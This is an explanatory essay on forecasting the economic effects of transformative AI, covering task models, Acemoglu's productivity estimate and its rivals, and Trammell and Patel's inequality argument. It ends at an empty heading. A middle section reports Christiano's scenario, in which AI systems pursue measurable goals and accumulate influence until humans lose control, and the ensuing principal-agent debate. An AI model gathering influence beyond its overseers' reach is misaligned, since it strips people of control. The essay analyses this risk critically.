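# Narrow economic models and integrative analysis in forecasting the effects of transformative AI

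## The question and the two ways of answering it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the work humans can. Herbert Simon forecast in 1960 that machines would soon replace all human labour. They did not, and nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines do most of the work. So forecasters have to reason about what would happen to growth, pay and ownership in such an economy, and they disagree about how to do it.

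In July 2026 more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which states that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement contains no estimates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that one of its organisers, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, compared economists' position to driving in fog. Existing forecasts differ widely. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, attributes much of the difference to assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how well one task can substitute for another, how fast firms adopt AI and whether it speeds up innovation.

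### What the forecasts are about

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, hardly grew before the Industrial Revolution. It has since grown by somewhat over two percent a year, which doubles it in about a generation. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, surveyed models whose predictions cover nearly every path: slower growth, a permanent step up, growth that keeps accelerating, and even infinite output in finite time. Infinite output is physically impossible, but an economy could resemble that last path for a while, until land or energy ran short. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, compare three scenarios for the United States. In the modest one, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme one, it is 32 percent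 higher and growing by 15 percent a year, a rate that doubles GDP in five years.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and software. In the extreme scenario the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. This fall alone does not make workers poorer, because pay also depends on output per worker. If output per worker grew tenfold, average pay would double if the labour share fell from 60 to 12 percent, and halve if it fell to 3 percent. This is why Trammell and Korinek (2023), in the later version of their survey, conclude that full automation of production would sharply raise growth and lower the labour share, but leave open whether wages would rise or fall.

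Forecasters also argue about total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and about who owns the capital. A capital share of 55 percent has different consequences if everybody holds some capital than if a few firms hold nearly all of it.

How the labour share changes depends heavily on how easily machines can replace people. Two inputs are gross substitutes if one's share of income rises when it becomes more plentiful, and gross complements if its share falls. Trammell and Korinek give food and other goods as an example of poor substitutes. People spent much of their income on food when it was scarce, and a smaller share as it became plentiful. Factory goods are good substitutes for handmade ones, so people spent a growing share of their income on factory goods as they became more plentiful.

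Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price moves by one percent. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are gross substitutes, and inputs with one below 1 are gross complements. Take an economy with one worker and one machine, and add machines. A standard formula gives output as (√machines + √workers)² when the elasticity is 2, and as 1 ÷ (1/machines + 1/workers) when it is ½. Setting output and the wage to 1 at the start:

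| Machines | Substitutes: output | Labour share | Wage | Complements: output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 33% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 80% | 2.56 |
| 100 | 30.25 | 9% | 5.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.92 |

When machines and workers are complements, adding machines can never quite double output, because there is still only one worker. The worker is a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits total output however plentiful the others become. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes economic history in terms of bottlenecks. Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck and wages were low. Since then, labour has been the bottleneck and wages have risen enormously. In this account, AI that makes human-level intelligence reproducible would remove that bottleneck too.

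The wage rises in every row of the table, even where the worker's share collapses, because the formula assumes that an extra machine makes an hour of work more valuable. Under that assumption, adding machines cannot lower pay. For pay to fall, a model has to let machines take over work that people were doing. Most economists now do this with a task model, which treats production as many tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Korinek and colleagues treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task, and the tasks themselves as gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. They note that published estimates run from below 1 to above 1. The choice of elasticity matters a good deal. Jones and Tonetti, who also assume that tasks substitute poorly for one another, find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly even after machines have taken over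 most tasks.

### Narrowing the view or broadening it

The table is a small example of the problem that Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, raised in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026). Kulveit describes economic reasoning as a projection, in which the economist reduces an enormously complex world to something like ten numbers and a few differential equations. Solving the equations is relatively easy, and economists usually get it right. Choosing what to keep is harder. The usual choices mostly worked well for earlier technologies, even when technologists were promising upheaval. Kulveit worries that AGI could change things that economists leave out so routinely that they no longer notice, such as who enforces property rights or whether people's preferences stay their own.

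He also suspects that the mathematics adds less support than it appears to, because there are so many possible models that an economist with different intuitions could have found other equations leading to other conclusions. This is a fair warning, but it understates what economists can learn from a model. Korinek and colleagues were surprised to find that AI's help with research adds under one percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. The result follows from their assumption that physical tasks hold research back, and they call it a likely lower bound because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. Readers need to know what was left out to interpret the result.

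Kulveit sees two sound responses when the usual projection may fail. One is to build a local model, which is meant to hold only in a limited domain, and write down its assumptions. The model's scope conditions are the circumstances that must hold for its result to apply. Anything else the result depends on, but that the author doesn't state, is an implicit assumption. Korinek and colleagues mostly take this approach. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say that these are not predictions. They list what they leave out, including catastrophic risk, political economy and financial disruption, and they stop at 2030 largely because they do not model rapid advances in robotics. They offer a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what happens if a stated scenario comes about.

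The other response is integrative analysis, which follows every crucial consideration, meaning any that could reverse the conclusion, into whatever discipline it belongs to. If the answer depends on secure property, the analyst has to think about governance, and if governance depends on force, the analyst has to think about military technology. Kulveit thinks this is hard, but necessary for anyone who wants policy recommendations or an unconditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen, all things considered. The drawback is that a reader can check a derivation line by line but has no comparable way to check that an analyst has thought of everything.

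Kulveit thinks the mistake is to do narrow work and present it as broad. In his account, a paper's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but summaries and posts then drop the assumptions and apply the conclusion much more widely. He does not accuse many economists of explicitly claiming to have covered everything. His examples of the mistake are Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", which predicts modest productivity gains, and Philip Trammell's "Capital in the 22nd Century". He supports the criticism with a rough calculation that a model ignoring ten crucial considerations holds in only 0.6 percent of possible worlds.

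One commenter on the essay agreed that assumptions matter most but wanted an example of a model whose conclusion fails. The commenter argued that models that yield explosive growth or a shrinking labour share seem to reach the same conclusions whether or not AI systems consume goods or influence human tastes. Kulveit replied that the central assumptions in both of his examples are implicit and unlikely to hold, which only partly answers this good objection. The commenter then suggested as a compromise that Trammell state that he assumes well-aligned AI and surviving institutions, without having to list ten assumptions.

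Kulveit thought the commenter's short disclaimer was too little, and his reason concerns what "ownership" means in these forecasts. Suppose a rich philanthropist sets up a foundation, run by AI systems, to advance science, and it keeps its intellectual property and reinvests the proceeds. No AI has disobeyed anybody, and an accountant could book the capital as serving a human purpose, yet none of the income reaches people and nobody can redirect it. This hardly matters for a forecast of GDP, but it can change a forecast of who gets the income, so the disclaimer would be enough for some of Trammell's questions and not for others.

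### An older version of the dispute

Economists and AI researchers had much the same argument several years earlier about principal-agent theory. In this theory, a principal pays an agent to act for them, as an owner pays a manager. If the owner could see everything the manager knows and does, the contract could penalise every lapse. Since the owner can't, the manager may be able to collect something extra, which economists call an agency rent.

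In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and some of them accumulate influence until humans lose control. The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this looked like an agency problem, and that he knew of nothing in the very large literature on such problems that supported failures on this scale. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet still find that agents earn modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and argued that it is far from obvious the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should carry the burden of argument.

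Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed that literature and consulted economists who work on it. They found that it doesn't conflict with Christiano's scenario but provides little information about it. Agency theory can help estimate how much an agent extracts while doing its job, but it doesn't cover what the agent later does with the proceeds. For example, agency rents don't include the loss when a servant uses her saved wages to buy a gun and shoots her employer.

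Their sharpest point concerned accidents, where an AI system takes a harmful action that its designers never foresaw. In the vast majority of principal-agent models the principal knows every action open to the agent. An economist who uses such a model has assumed the accident away, so the modest rents that come out are no evidence against it. Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal, and found two. And they pointed out that most of the theory presupposes enforceable contracts, the weakness on which the researcher Stuart Armstrong had already pressed Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*

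In the comments, Hanson objected that Carlier and Davidson had summarised him as treating the literature as strong evidence, when he had made a claim about where the burden of argument lies. He also called their complaint generic, because one can say of any theory that it rests on unproven assumptions and that its conclusions are sensitive to them. This objection has some force against their remark that existing models are brittle, but much less against their point about accidents, where they identify a particular assumption and show that it presupposes an answer to the disputed question. Hanson's better reply was that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, so economists could model unawareness if it mattered. Carlier and Davidson answered that the results of the few such models mostly reflect what the modeller put in.

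They still wanted to use the theory, and thought new agency models could help estimate how much rent AI systems might extract. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring would raise rents, while easy copying would lower them by making agents compete. Their draft also shows how easy it is to overlook a scope condition. It said that agents will inevitably extract some rents. A reader, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model with imperfect monitoring in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the rent is zero, and they weakened the claim to say that agents "could" extract some rents.

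### Who argues what now

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes shares Kulveit's concern. He argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI* that habits of thought formed on past economies generalise badly to AGI, though he has since regretted some of the tone and says economists are no more to blame than computer scientists or neuroscientists. Some economists are also worried. In a speech published on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, discussed eight major assumptions of economics that AI may unsettle. An economist commenting on Kulveit's essay said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risk, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

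Hanson's position still has defenders. Another of Kulveit's commenters argued that economists have long explained property rights within their own theory, and that prices would keep gathering dispersed information even if AI systems owned capital and copied themselves. Acemoglu, whose model Kulveit criticises, nevertheless signed the July 2026 statement, so his modest estimates evidently do not commit him to expecting little change.

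Many economists do both kinds of work. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a September 2025 conference whose contributors had to assume transformative AI and work out its effects in their own area. Some wrote compact models of knowledge work or taxation. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig asked whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which makes control of the AI systems a question of political power.

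Kulveit cites Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake. Korinek is also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. He and Donghyun Suh simulated a transition to AGI in which output grows more than tenfold while wages collapse. He and the political scientist Stephanie Bell argued that rising inequality could erode democracy, which would in turn deepen inequality. The economic modelling and the political analysis mostly appear in separate papers. The 2026 scenarios, for example, leave out political economy, so in them a fall in the labour share from 60 to 45 percent has no effect on how the country is governed.

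## Local models: one formula and where it holds

A local model relates a few variables, some measured and some derived, through assumptions about how they behave, usually written as equations. The result follows from those assumptions and applies only where the scope conditions hold. Anyone with the training can check the derivation on paper, but they need empirical evidence to check the scope conditions.

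No economic assumption is exactly true, so a modeller needs to know which inaccuracies matter. In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. One of his examples, according to a reviewer for the Cato Institute, is the minimum wage. If employers have to pay the going wage, a higher minimum makes workers more expensive and employers lay some of them off. But if one employer dominates the local job market, it can keep pay low by hiring fewer people. A minimum wage removes that incentive, so up to a point the employer hires more. Both derivations are correct, and which one applies to a given town depends on whether employers there can influence wages.

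Rodrik argues in *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018) that economics grows by adding models, and that the skill lies in choosing among them. He thinks economists rarely discard models that fail tests, though they often say they do, and that they shouldn't do it much, because societies change and a model that fails here and now may work later or elsewhere. In his account, Keynesian models were little help with the supply shocks of the 1970s, and the models that succeeded them may have done reasonably well in the 1990s, but the Keynesian models became relevant again after the 2008 financial crisis.

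Rodrik suggests four checks: whether the critical assumptions fit the setting, whether the mechanism is really at work, whether the direct predictions come true, and whether the side predictions do. Someone forecasting transformative AI can make only some of these checks, because there is no such economy to compare the predictions with. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, put the procedure into formal logic and worried that it could fail to rule out enough models even in ordinary cases. Rodrik conceded the problem but replied that models at least let economists agree on where their disagreements lie.

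A single model of everything would avoid the choice, but it would be impractical. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins considered building one for animal populations that age, evolve and compete all at once. He guessed that it would take about 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. The computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and nobody could have made sense of the answer anyway. Computers have since improved, but the measurements would still be difficult to make and the answer difficult to interpret.

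Levins concluded that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as one would like, so modellers give up one of the three. Many fishery biologists give up generality, measuring the few things that drive a particular stock in the short run to get exact, testable predictions about it. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism, writing general equations with exact solutions and hoping that the errors cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only, for example, which of two quantities would be larger.

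The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the three properties can't always vary independently, so there is no necessary trade-off between them. Jay Odenbaugh, in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022), defends the trade-off as a consequence of complex systems and limited human abilities. That version of the claim is the one that matters to a forecaster. Levins told his critics that he had never meant the three strategies as a complete list.

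He also made the useful point that whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the question being asked. The founders of population genetics all assumed a constant environment, though they knew that environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution at all, and a varying environment would have needlessly complicated that question. By the 1960s biologists were asking how species adapt to variable environments, so the assumption was no longer acceptable.

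Levins checked whether a result came from his simplifications by working the same problem with several models that simplified it in different ways. He trusted the results they had in common, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The claim that faster-breeding species have smaller average populations failed this test. It follows from the standard equation for population growth, but adding a single term for losses to outside predators can reverse it. Michael Weisberg's *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) interprets Levins's whole article as a justification for using several idealised models, which brings Levins close to Rodrik.

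### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu's ten-year forecast for AI resembles the fishery biologists' work in using a few measured inputs to produce an exact number. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from a task model in which AI either takes over a task or makes a worker better at it. It then uses a version of Hulten's theorem to turn savings on individual tasks into a TFP gain for the whole economy.

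The theorem applies to an economy with competitive markets. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, then

percentage gain in TFP ≈ the activity's share of GDP × the percentage cost saving.

If haircuts make up 1 percent of GDP and become 10 percent cheaper to provide, TFP rises by about 0.1 percent. Cheaper haircuts will also shift workers and spending across the economy, but we can ignore these shifts when calculating the gain. In competitive markets, the last hour of work is worth about the same in every use, because otherwise somebody would already have moved it, so moving a few more hours gains almost nothing.

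This is a first-order approximation, which means that it keeps the part of the effect that is proportional to the change and drops the parts that grow with its square or faster. It works for small changes. For large ones, the activity's share of GDP moves, and the direction depends on the elasticity of substitution. Take tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP, and let them get cheaper while every other task costs what it did before. With an elasticity of ½, the cost of producing everything becomes (0.2√c + 0.8)², where c is the new cost of the cheaper tasks as a fraction of the old. With an elasticity of 2 it becomes 1 ÷ (0.2/c + 0.8). The gains in productivity are:

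| Fall in the tasks' cost | Share held at 20% | Tasks are complements (½) | Tasks are substitutes (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 58% | 34% | 180% |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks hardly matters when the cost saving is 10 percent, but it matters more than anything else when the saving is 90 percent. If the tasks are complements, the ones that stay expensive become a bottleneck, and productivity would rise by only 56 percent even if the others cost nothing. If they are substitutes, people buy far more of the ones that become cheap.

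Acemoglu needs four inputs, because he breaks both the GDP share and the cost saving into two. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), go through where each number comes from:

- Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9 percent of GDP. Eloundou and colleagues estimated this by asking which tasks language models could significantly speed up.
- Using AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of those tasks. Svanberg and colleagues found this figure for computer vision, at the costs of the time.
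- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of two studies, one with a gain of 40 percent for analysts and one with 14 percent for customer-service staff.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value of exposed work. The saving applies only to that part.

Multiplying the first two gives 0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046, so firms use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's work. Multiplying the last two gives 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, so that work becomes 14.4 percent cheaper. Multiplying these two results gives 0.0066, which is the paper's estimate of a 0.66 percent increase in TFP over ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year.

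The approximation introduces little error here. With the same inputs, the exact formulas give 0.69 percent if tasks are complements and 0.78 percent if they are substitutes.

The April 2024 draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71 percent, which is the formula's result with a labour share of 57 percent. Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this, he predicts less than 0.53 percent. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger than the effect on TFP, and MIT's Sloan business school reported it as about 1 percent over the decade.

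### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the research into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. That is 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times his result. The comparison by the MIT Stone Center, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, puts the two sets of inputs side by side. Changing them one at a time, starting from Acemoglu's, shows how much each contributes:

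| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The exposure estimate contributes most, tripling the result by itself. Exposure and profitability together bring the gain to 4.3 percent, and the larger cost saving accounts for most of the remaining gap.

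Estimates of exposure differ largely because researchers define it differently. Eloundou and colleagues looked at individual tasks, as did Gmyrek and colleagues, who found 18.5 percent for advanced countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues looked at the abilities that occupations require, and found about 60 percent for the United States. Aghion and Bunel use the 60 percent. They acknowledge that it is not a share of GDP, and assume that exposed work isn't concentrated in a few industries. AI can have some of the abilities an occupation requires and still be unable to speed up most of its tasks, so 60 percent looks high for the AI of 2024. It may still be a better guess than 20 percent for the AI of 2034.

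Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on profitability. The 23 percent figure holds only at the costs of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves projected that if costs fall by 50 percent a year, using AI will be profitable in about 80 percent of exposed tasks after ten years. Aghion and Bunel assumed a slower decline of 22 percent a year, which matches one estimate of the fall in computing costs, and got about 50 percent.

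The two papers' estimates of cost savings differ partly because they include different experiments. Acemoglu left out a study that found a 56 percent gain for programmers because the task was so narrowly defined, but Aghion and Bunel include it. They also put the customer-service gain at 25 percent instead of 14, because it grew in the months after the firm introduced the tool. Both dropping the programming study and using the later customer-service figure seem fair. Averaging that 25 percent with the 40 percent gain from the remaining study gives about 33 percent, which is between the two papers' numbers.

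Aghion and Bunel also multiplied together the lowest published value of every input, and then the highest, which gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range, and Aghion and Bunel's preferred estimate of 0.68 is near the middle.

The Stone Center has since added the September 2026 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues to its comparison. Their inputs measure slightly different quantities and cover six years, to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of tasks by then, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), close to Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. In the extreme scenario, half of all tasks are affected, and firms use AI in 60 percent of the cases where they could. Multiplying the four inputs gives TFP gains of 0.72, 3.24 and 14.4 percent for the three scenarios, compared with 0.7, 3.1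 and 13.4 percent in the full model. Hulten's shortcut is therefore off by only one percentage point even when AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, while the choice of inputs changes the result twentyfold.

This is a good example of what Rodrik said models are for. None of these economists disputes the multiplication, and a reader can trace most of a tenfold difference between two forecasts to their assumptions about how many tasks are exposed and how fast AI gets cheaper. But all three papers use the same formula, so their agreement on it isn't a robust result in Levins's sense.

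Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, based on how much productivity growth rose during earlier technological waves. In Europe it rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s, as electricity spread. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI is comparable, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. This method avoids the exposure estimates, but it assumes that AI is comparable to electricity and computers, which is much of what forecasters disagree about.

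### What has to be true for 0.66 percent

**AI has to stay roughly as it was in 2023.** The exposure estimate and the two worker studies concern language models and assistants from about that time, and the profitability figure concerns computer vision at the costs of the time. The ten-year forecast therefore holds only if AI neither becomes able to do many more tasks nor becomes much cheaper over the decade. Acemoglu says in his abstract that he uses "existing estimates", but he doesn't make the ten-year figure conditional on those estimates continuing to hold. Of the scope conditions, this one is closest to an implicit assumption, and it covers the two inputs that matter most.

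On Levins's account of simplification, a model can legitimately hold AI fixed to estimate how much the economy would gain if firms adopted the tools they could already buy. The same assumption works poorly for estimating the effects of AI over a decade in which developers keep improving it.

**The gains have to come from cheaper labour on existing tasks.** Acemoglu lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks, helping workers with theirs, improving work that machines already do, and creating new tasks. The headline number covers only the first two. He sets aside improvements to existing machine work, such as inventory control or IT security. His one-sentence reason is that generative AI affects quite different tasks from those that earlier digital technology automated. That reason is rather thin, since the kind of neural network behind chatbots also helps to steer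 driverless cars and detect card fraud.

The abstract also makes the result conditional on AI's effects coming from savings "at the task level", which leaves out gains from reorganising a firm. Such gains can be large, as they were with electricity. In a factory built around water or steam power, one long shaft turned every machine, so the machines had to stand along it. When factories first switched to electricity, they kept the shaft. The large gains came from the 1910s on, when each machine got its own small motor and owners could rearrange the floor, which led to the assembly line. Multiplying the share of tasks using power by the saving on power would have missed nearly all of those gains.

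**New products have to add little.** Acemoglu states this exclusion too, and concedes that new tasks and products would add to GDP and could raise productivity growth. He gives more attention to harmful new tasks, such as designing systems for online manipulation. Using evidence about social media, he calculates that such tasks might raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering people's welfare by 0.72 percent. He reasonably points out that GDP can count harmful things as gains, but he makes no similar calculation for beneficial new products, and it is unclear why harmful ones would be easier to forecast.

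**AI has to contribute little to research.** Acemoglu states this condition too, saying he doesn't expect large-scale scientific advances from AI within ten years. Of the four conditions, this one could change the result most. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour once, and growth went back to normal when everybody had one. Acemoglu's formula assumes AI has this kind of one-time effect. The dynamo set off a long series of further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive, so their effects on growth lasted longer. Baily and colleagues regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

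Aghion and Bunel's version does the same, as they state in their abstract. They expect the gains from automating production to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas automating the discovery of ideas would raise the growth rate permanently. They therefore suggest that 0.68 points a year may be too low. They say it may also be too high, because a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep new competitors out, as they think happened after the digital boom.

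### Whether the headline claims more than the calculation covers

Kulveit gave this paper as an example of narrow work presented as broad. That criticism is partly unfair, since Acemoglu states three of the four conditions, and the abstract introduces Hulten's theorem in a sentence that begins "So long as". But the title refers to the macroeconomics of AI, and the abstract gives the result as "no more than" 0.66 percent, which a reader will take as a ceiling on what AI can do for productivity. The calculation only estimates roughly what firms would gain by using the AI of 2023 to save labour on work they already do.

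Accounts of the paper also soon dropped the condition, which fits Kulveit's complaint about summaries. Marginal Revolution's quotation from the abstract in April 2024 began just after the sentence containing "So long as". MIT Sloan introduced the result as an estimate of how AI will affect the American economy over ten years.

The natural reply is that Acemoglu only set out to bound the near-term effects. Ten years is a short time for a new technology. Electricity took about thirty years to show up in productivity, and scientific discoveries also take time. Even Aghion and Bunel, who are more optimistic, point out that when AI proposes millions of new materials, someone still has to test them in a laboratory. If new products and science take longer than a decade to matter, a ten-year forecast can leave them out with little error.

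This is a good defence of two of the exclusions, but its strength depends on the starting date. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the thirty years are nearly over. If we count from the first widely used chatbots, in 2022, the large gains would come in the 2050s.

This defence doesn't cover the inputs. With Aghion and Bunel's figures for exposure and profitability, and Acemoglu's for everything else, the formula gives 4.3 percent over the same ten years, without any new products or scientific discoveries. Some of those figures are probably too high for the period. But a ceiling should still hold when the lowest published inputs are replaced with ones from the middle of the range, and this one doesn't. The corrections in the paper's abstract also all lower the estimate. Acemoglu adjusts for the tasks that AI will find harder, but not for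 AI getting cheaper or better. Later productivity data, whether closer to 0.07 or to 0.68 points a year, wouldn't by themselves show whether the inputs were right, since errors in them can cancel.

Rodrik would probably blame the way economists speak in public. He thinks that economics is in decent shape in the seminar room, and that problems arise when economists give advice without the caveats. The philosopher Uskali Mäki doubted that the discipline can be separated so neatly from its practitioners. He would like economists to attach a "model commentary" to each model, stating what it is meant to represent, for whom and for what purpose. Acemoglu's abstract contains some of this commentary, and the bloggers and reporters who left it out are responsible for the omission, but Acemoglu himself wrote the words "no more than".

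## Assumptions that economic models leave unstated

Acemoglu's ten-year forecast rests on four conditions, but he states only three. The unstated one is that AI stays roughly as it was in 2023. Most models leave some assumptions unstated, and many of these omissions don't matter.

An assumption, stated or implicit, is a harmless simplification if making it more realistic would barely change the result. Levins pointed out that this depends on the question. An economist who treats a whole country as a single producer can still estimate its GDP, but cannot study monopoly. So a critic has to show which result changes when they change an assumption.

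Kulveit lists six assumptions that advanced AI may break: only humans consume, people's preferences are stable, something outside the model enforces property rights, firms have boundaries, the agents in a market can be counted, and capital and labour are distinct. A commenter added that most models also assume competition. The essay by Trammell that Kulveit criticises is a good test case because several people have examined its premises in detail.

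### From full automation to unbounded inequality

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel respond to the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war intervenes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because people and machines have been gross complements, so when the rich accumulated machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. They compare the rich to the owners of oases in a desert. Any one owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes nearly worthless and the benefit goes to everybody else.

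They think this self-correction would end under full automation, where machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. An extra machine would then no longer need a worker to be useful, and the capital share of income would rise towards 100 percent.

After that, income depends almost entirely on who owns the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest income Gini on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the income Gini might settle at about 0.95 if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

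Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, because some people will save more than others and the rich will have better investments. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. If one fortune grows by 20 percent a year and another by 15 percent, the ratio between them multiplies about seventyfold in a century. They conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

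They say that they make no claim about when AGI will arrive or how long growth will last afterwards, and that they don't try to cover every consideration about AGI. Their stated aim is a conditional forecast of what follows if one accepts Piketty's model and believes that AI will eventually make it true. But in their subtitle they call Piketty "probably right about the future", which is an unconditional forecast, and they write that it seems hard to deny that full automation is coming. As with Acemoglu's "no more than", the line most people will remember is less careful than the body of the work.

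### What the conclusion needs

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists eight premises behind the argument. He counts four as explicit:

- AI helps to lock in a stable world in which people pass wealth to their descendants.
- Returns on capital are high, and higher for large fortunes.
- AI and robots can replace all labour.
- Governments never redistribute very much.

He marks the other four as implicit:

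- The universe goes on supporting humanity.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans stay in control of their decisions and invest sensibly, even though AI outmatches them.
- Everybody respects private property indefinitely, at any scale.

The tax proposal also needs a human government that can collect the tax. Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion about inequality follows from all eight premises, and calls this "basic math". He objects that the implicit premises assume away the most important questions. He asks why we should expect humans to keep the capital, or to survive, if machines can do everything. He is a little unfair in one respect, since Trammell and Patel do discuss whether ordinary people could keep control of the state. Kulveit acknowledged that discussion in a comment under their essay but found it unconvincing.

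The mathematics is less basic than Mowshowitz suggests. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make capital a good substitute for labour and that the capital share would then rise. But a rising share can stop at 60 or 80 percent. For labour's share to reach zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must grow without limit relative to labour. Capital can grow that way only if an extra machine always earns more than savers demand, however many machines already exist. Savers demand a return for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year, plus enough to cover depreciation.

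The formula for substitutes in the table near the start of this account, where output is proportional to (√machines + √workers)², shows how much this matters. Scale it so that the annual earnings of an extra machine fall towards 20 percent of its price as machines multiply, but never below. Let savers want 5 percent for their patience:

| Value a machine loses each year | Return savers need | What happens | Final labour share |
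|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | Machines always earn more, so savers add them forever | 0% |
| 30% | 35% | Savers stop once earnings fall to 35% | 43% |

With this formula, the capital share at the stopping point is the lowest possible return divided by the return savers need, here 20 ÷ 35, or 57 percent. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. They use it to argue that owners could quickly shift their capital out of a high-tax country, but such fast depreciation also makes it harder for capital to accumulate. Albrecht points out that the same fast progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete.

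Trammell and Patel reasonably answer that they expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent. If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in a year, a loss of 30 percent is no obstacle. Whether the labour share falls to zero or stops before reaching it therefore depends on how fast machines can reproduce themselves. Neither Mowshowitz's list nor Kulveit's includes this premise. It has nothing to do with AI systems owning or wanting things, which suggests that critics from outside economics don't always find the assumption that matters most.

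### Who owns and who consumes

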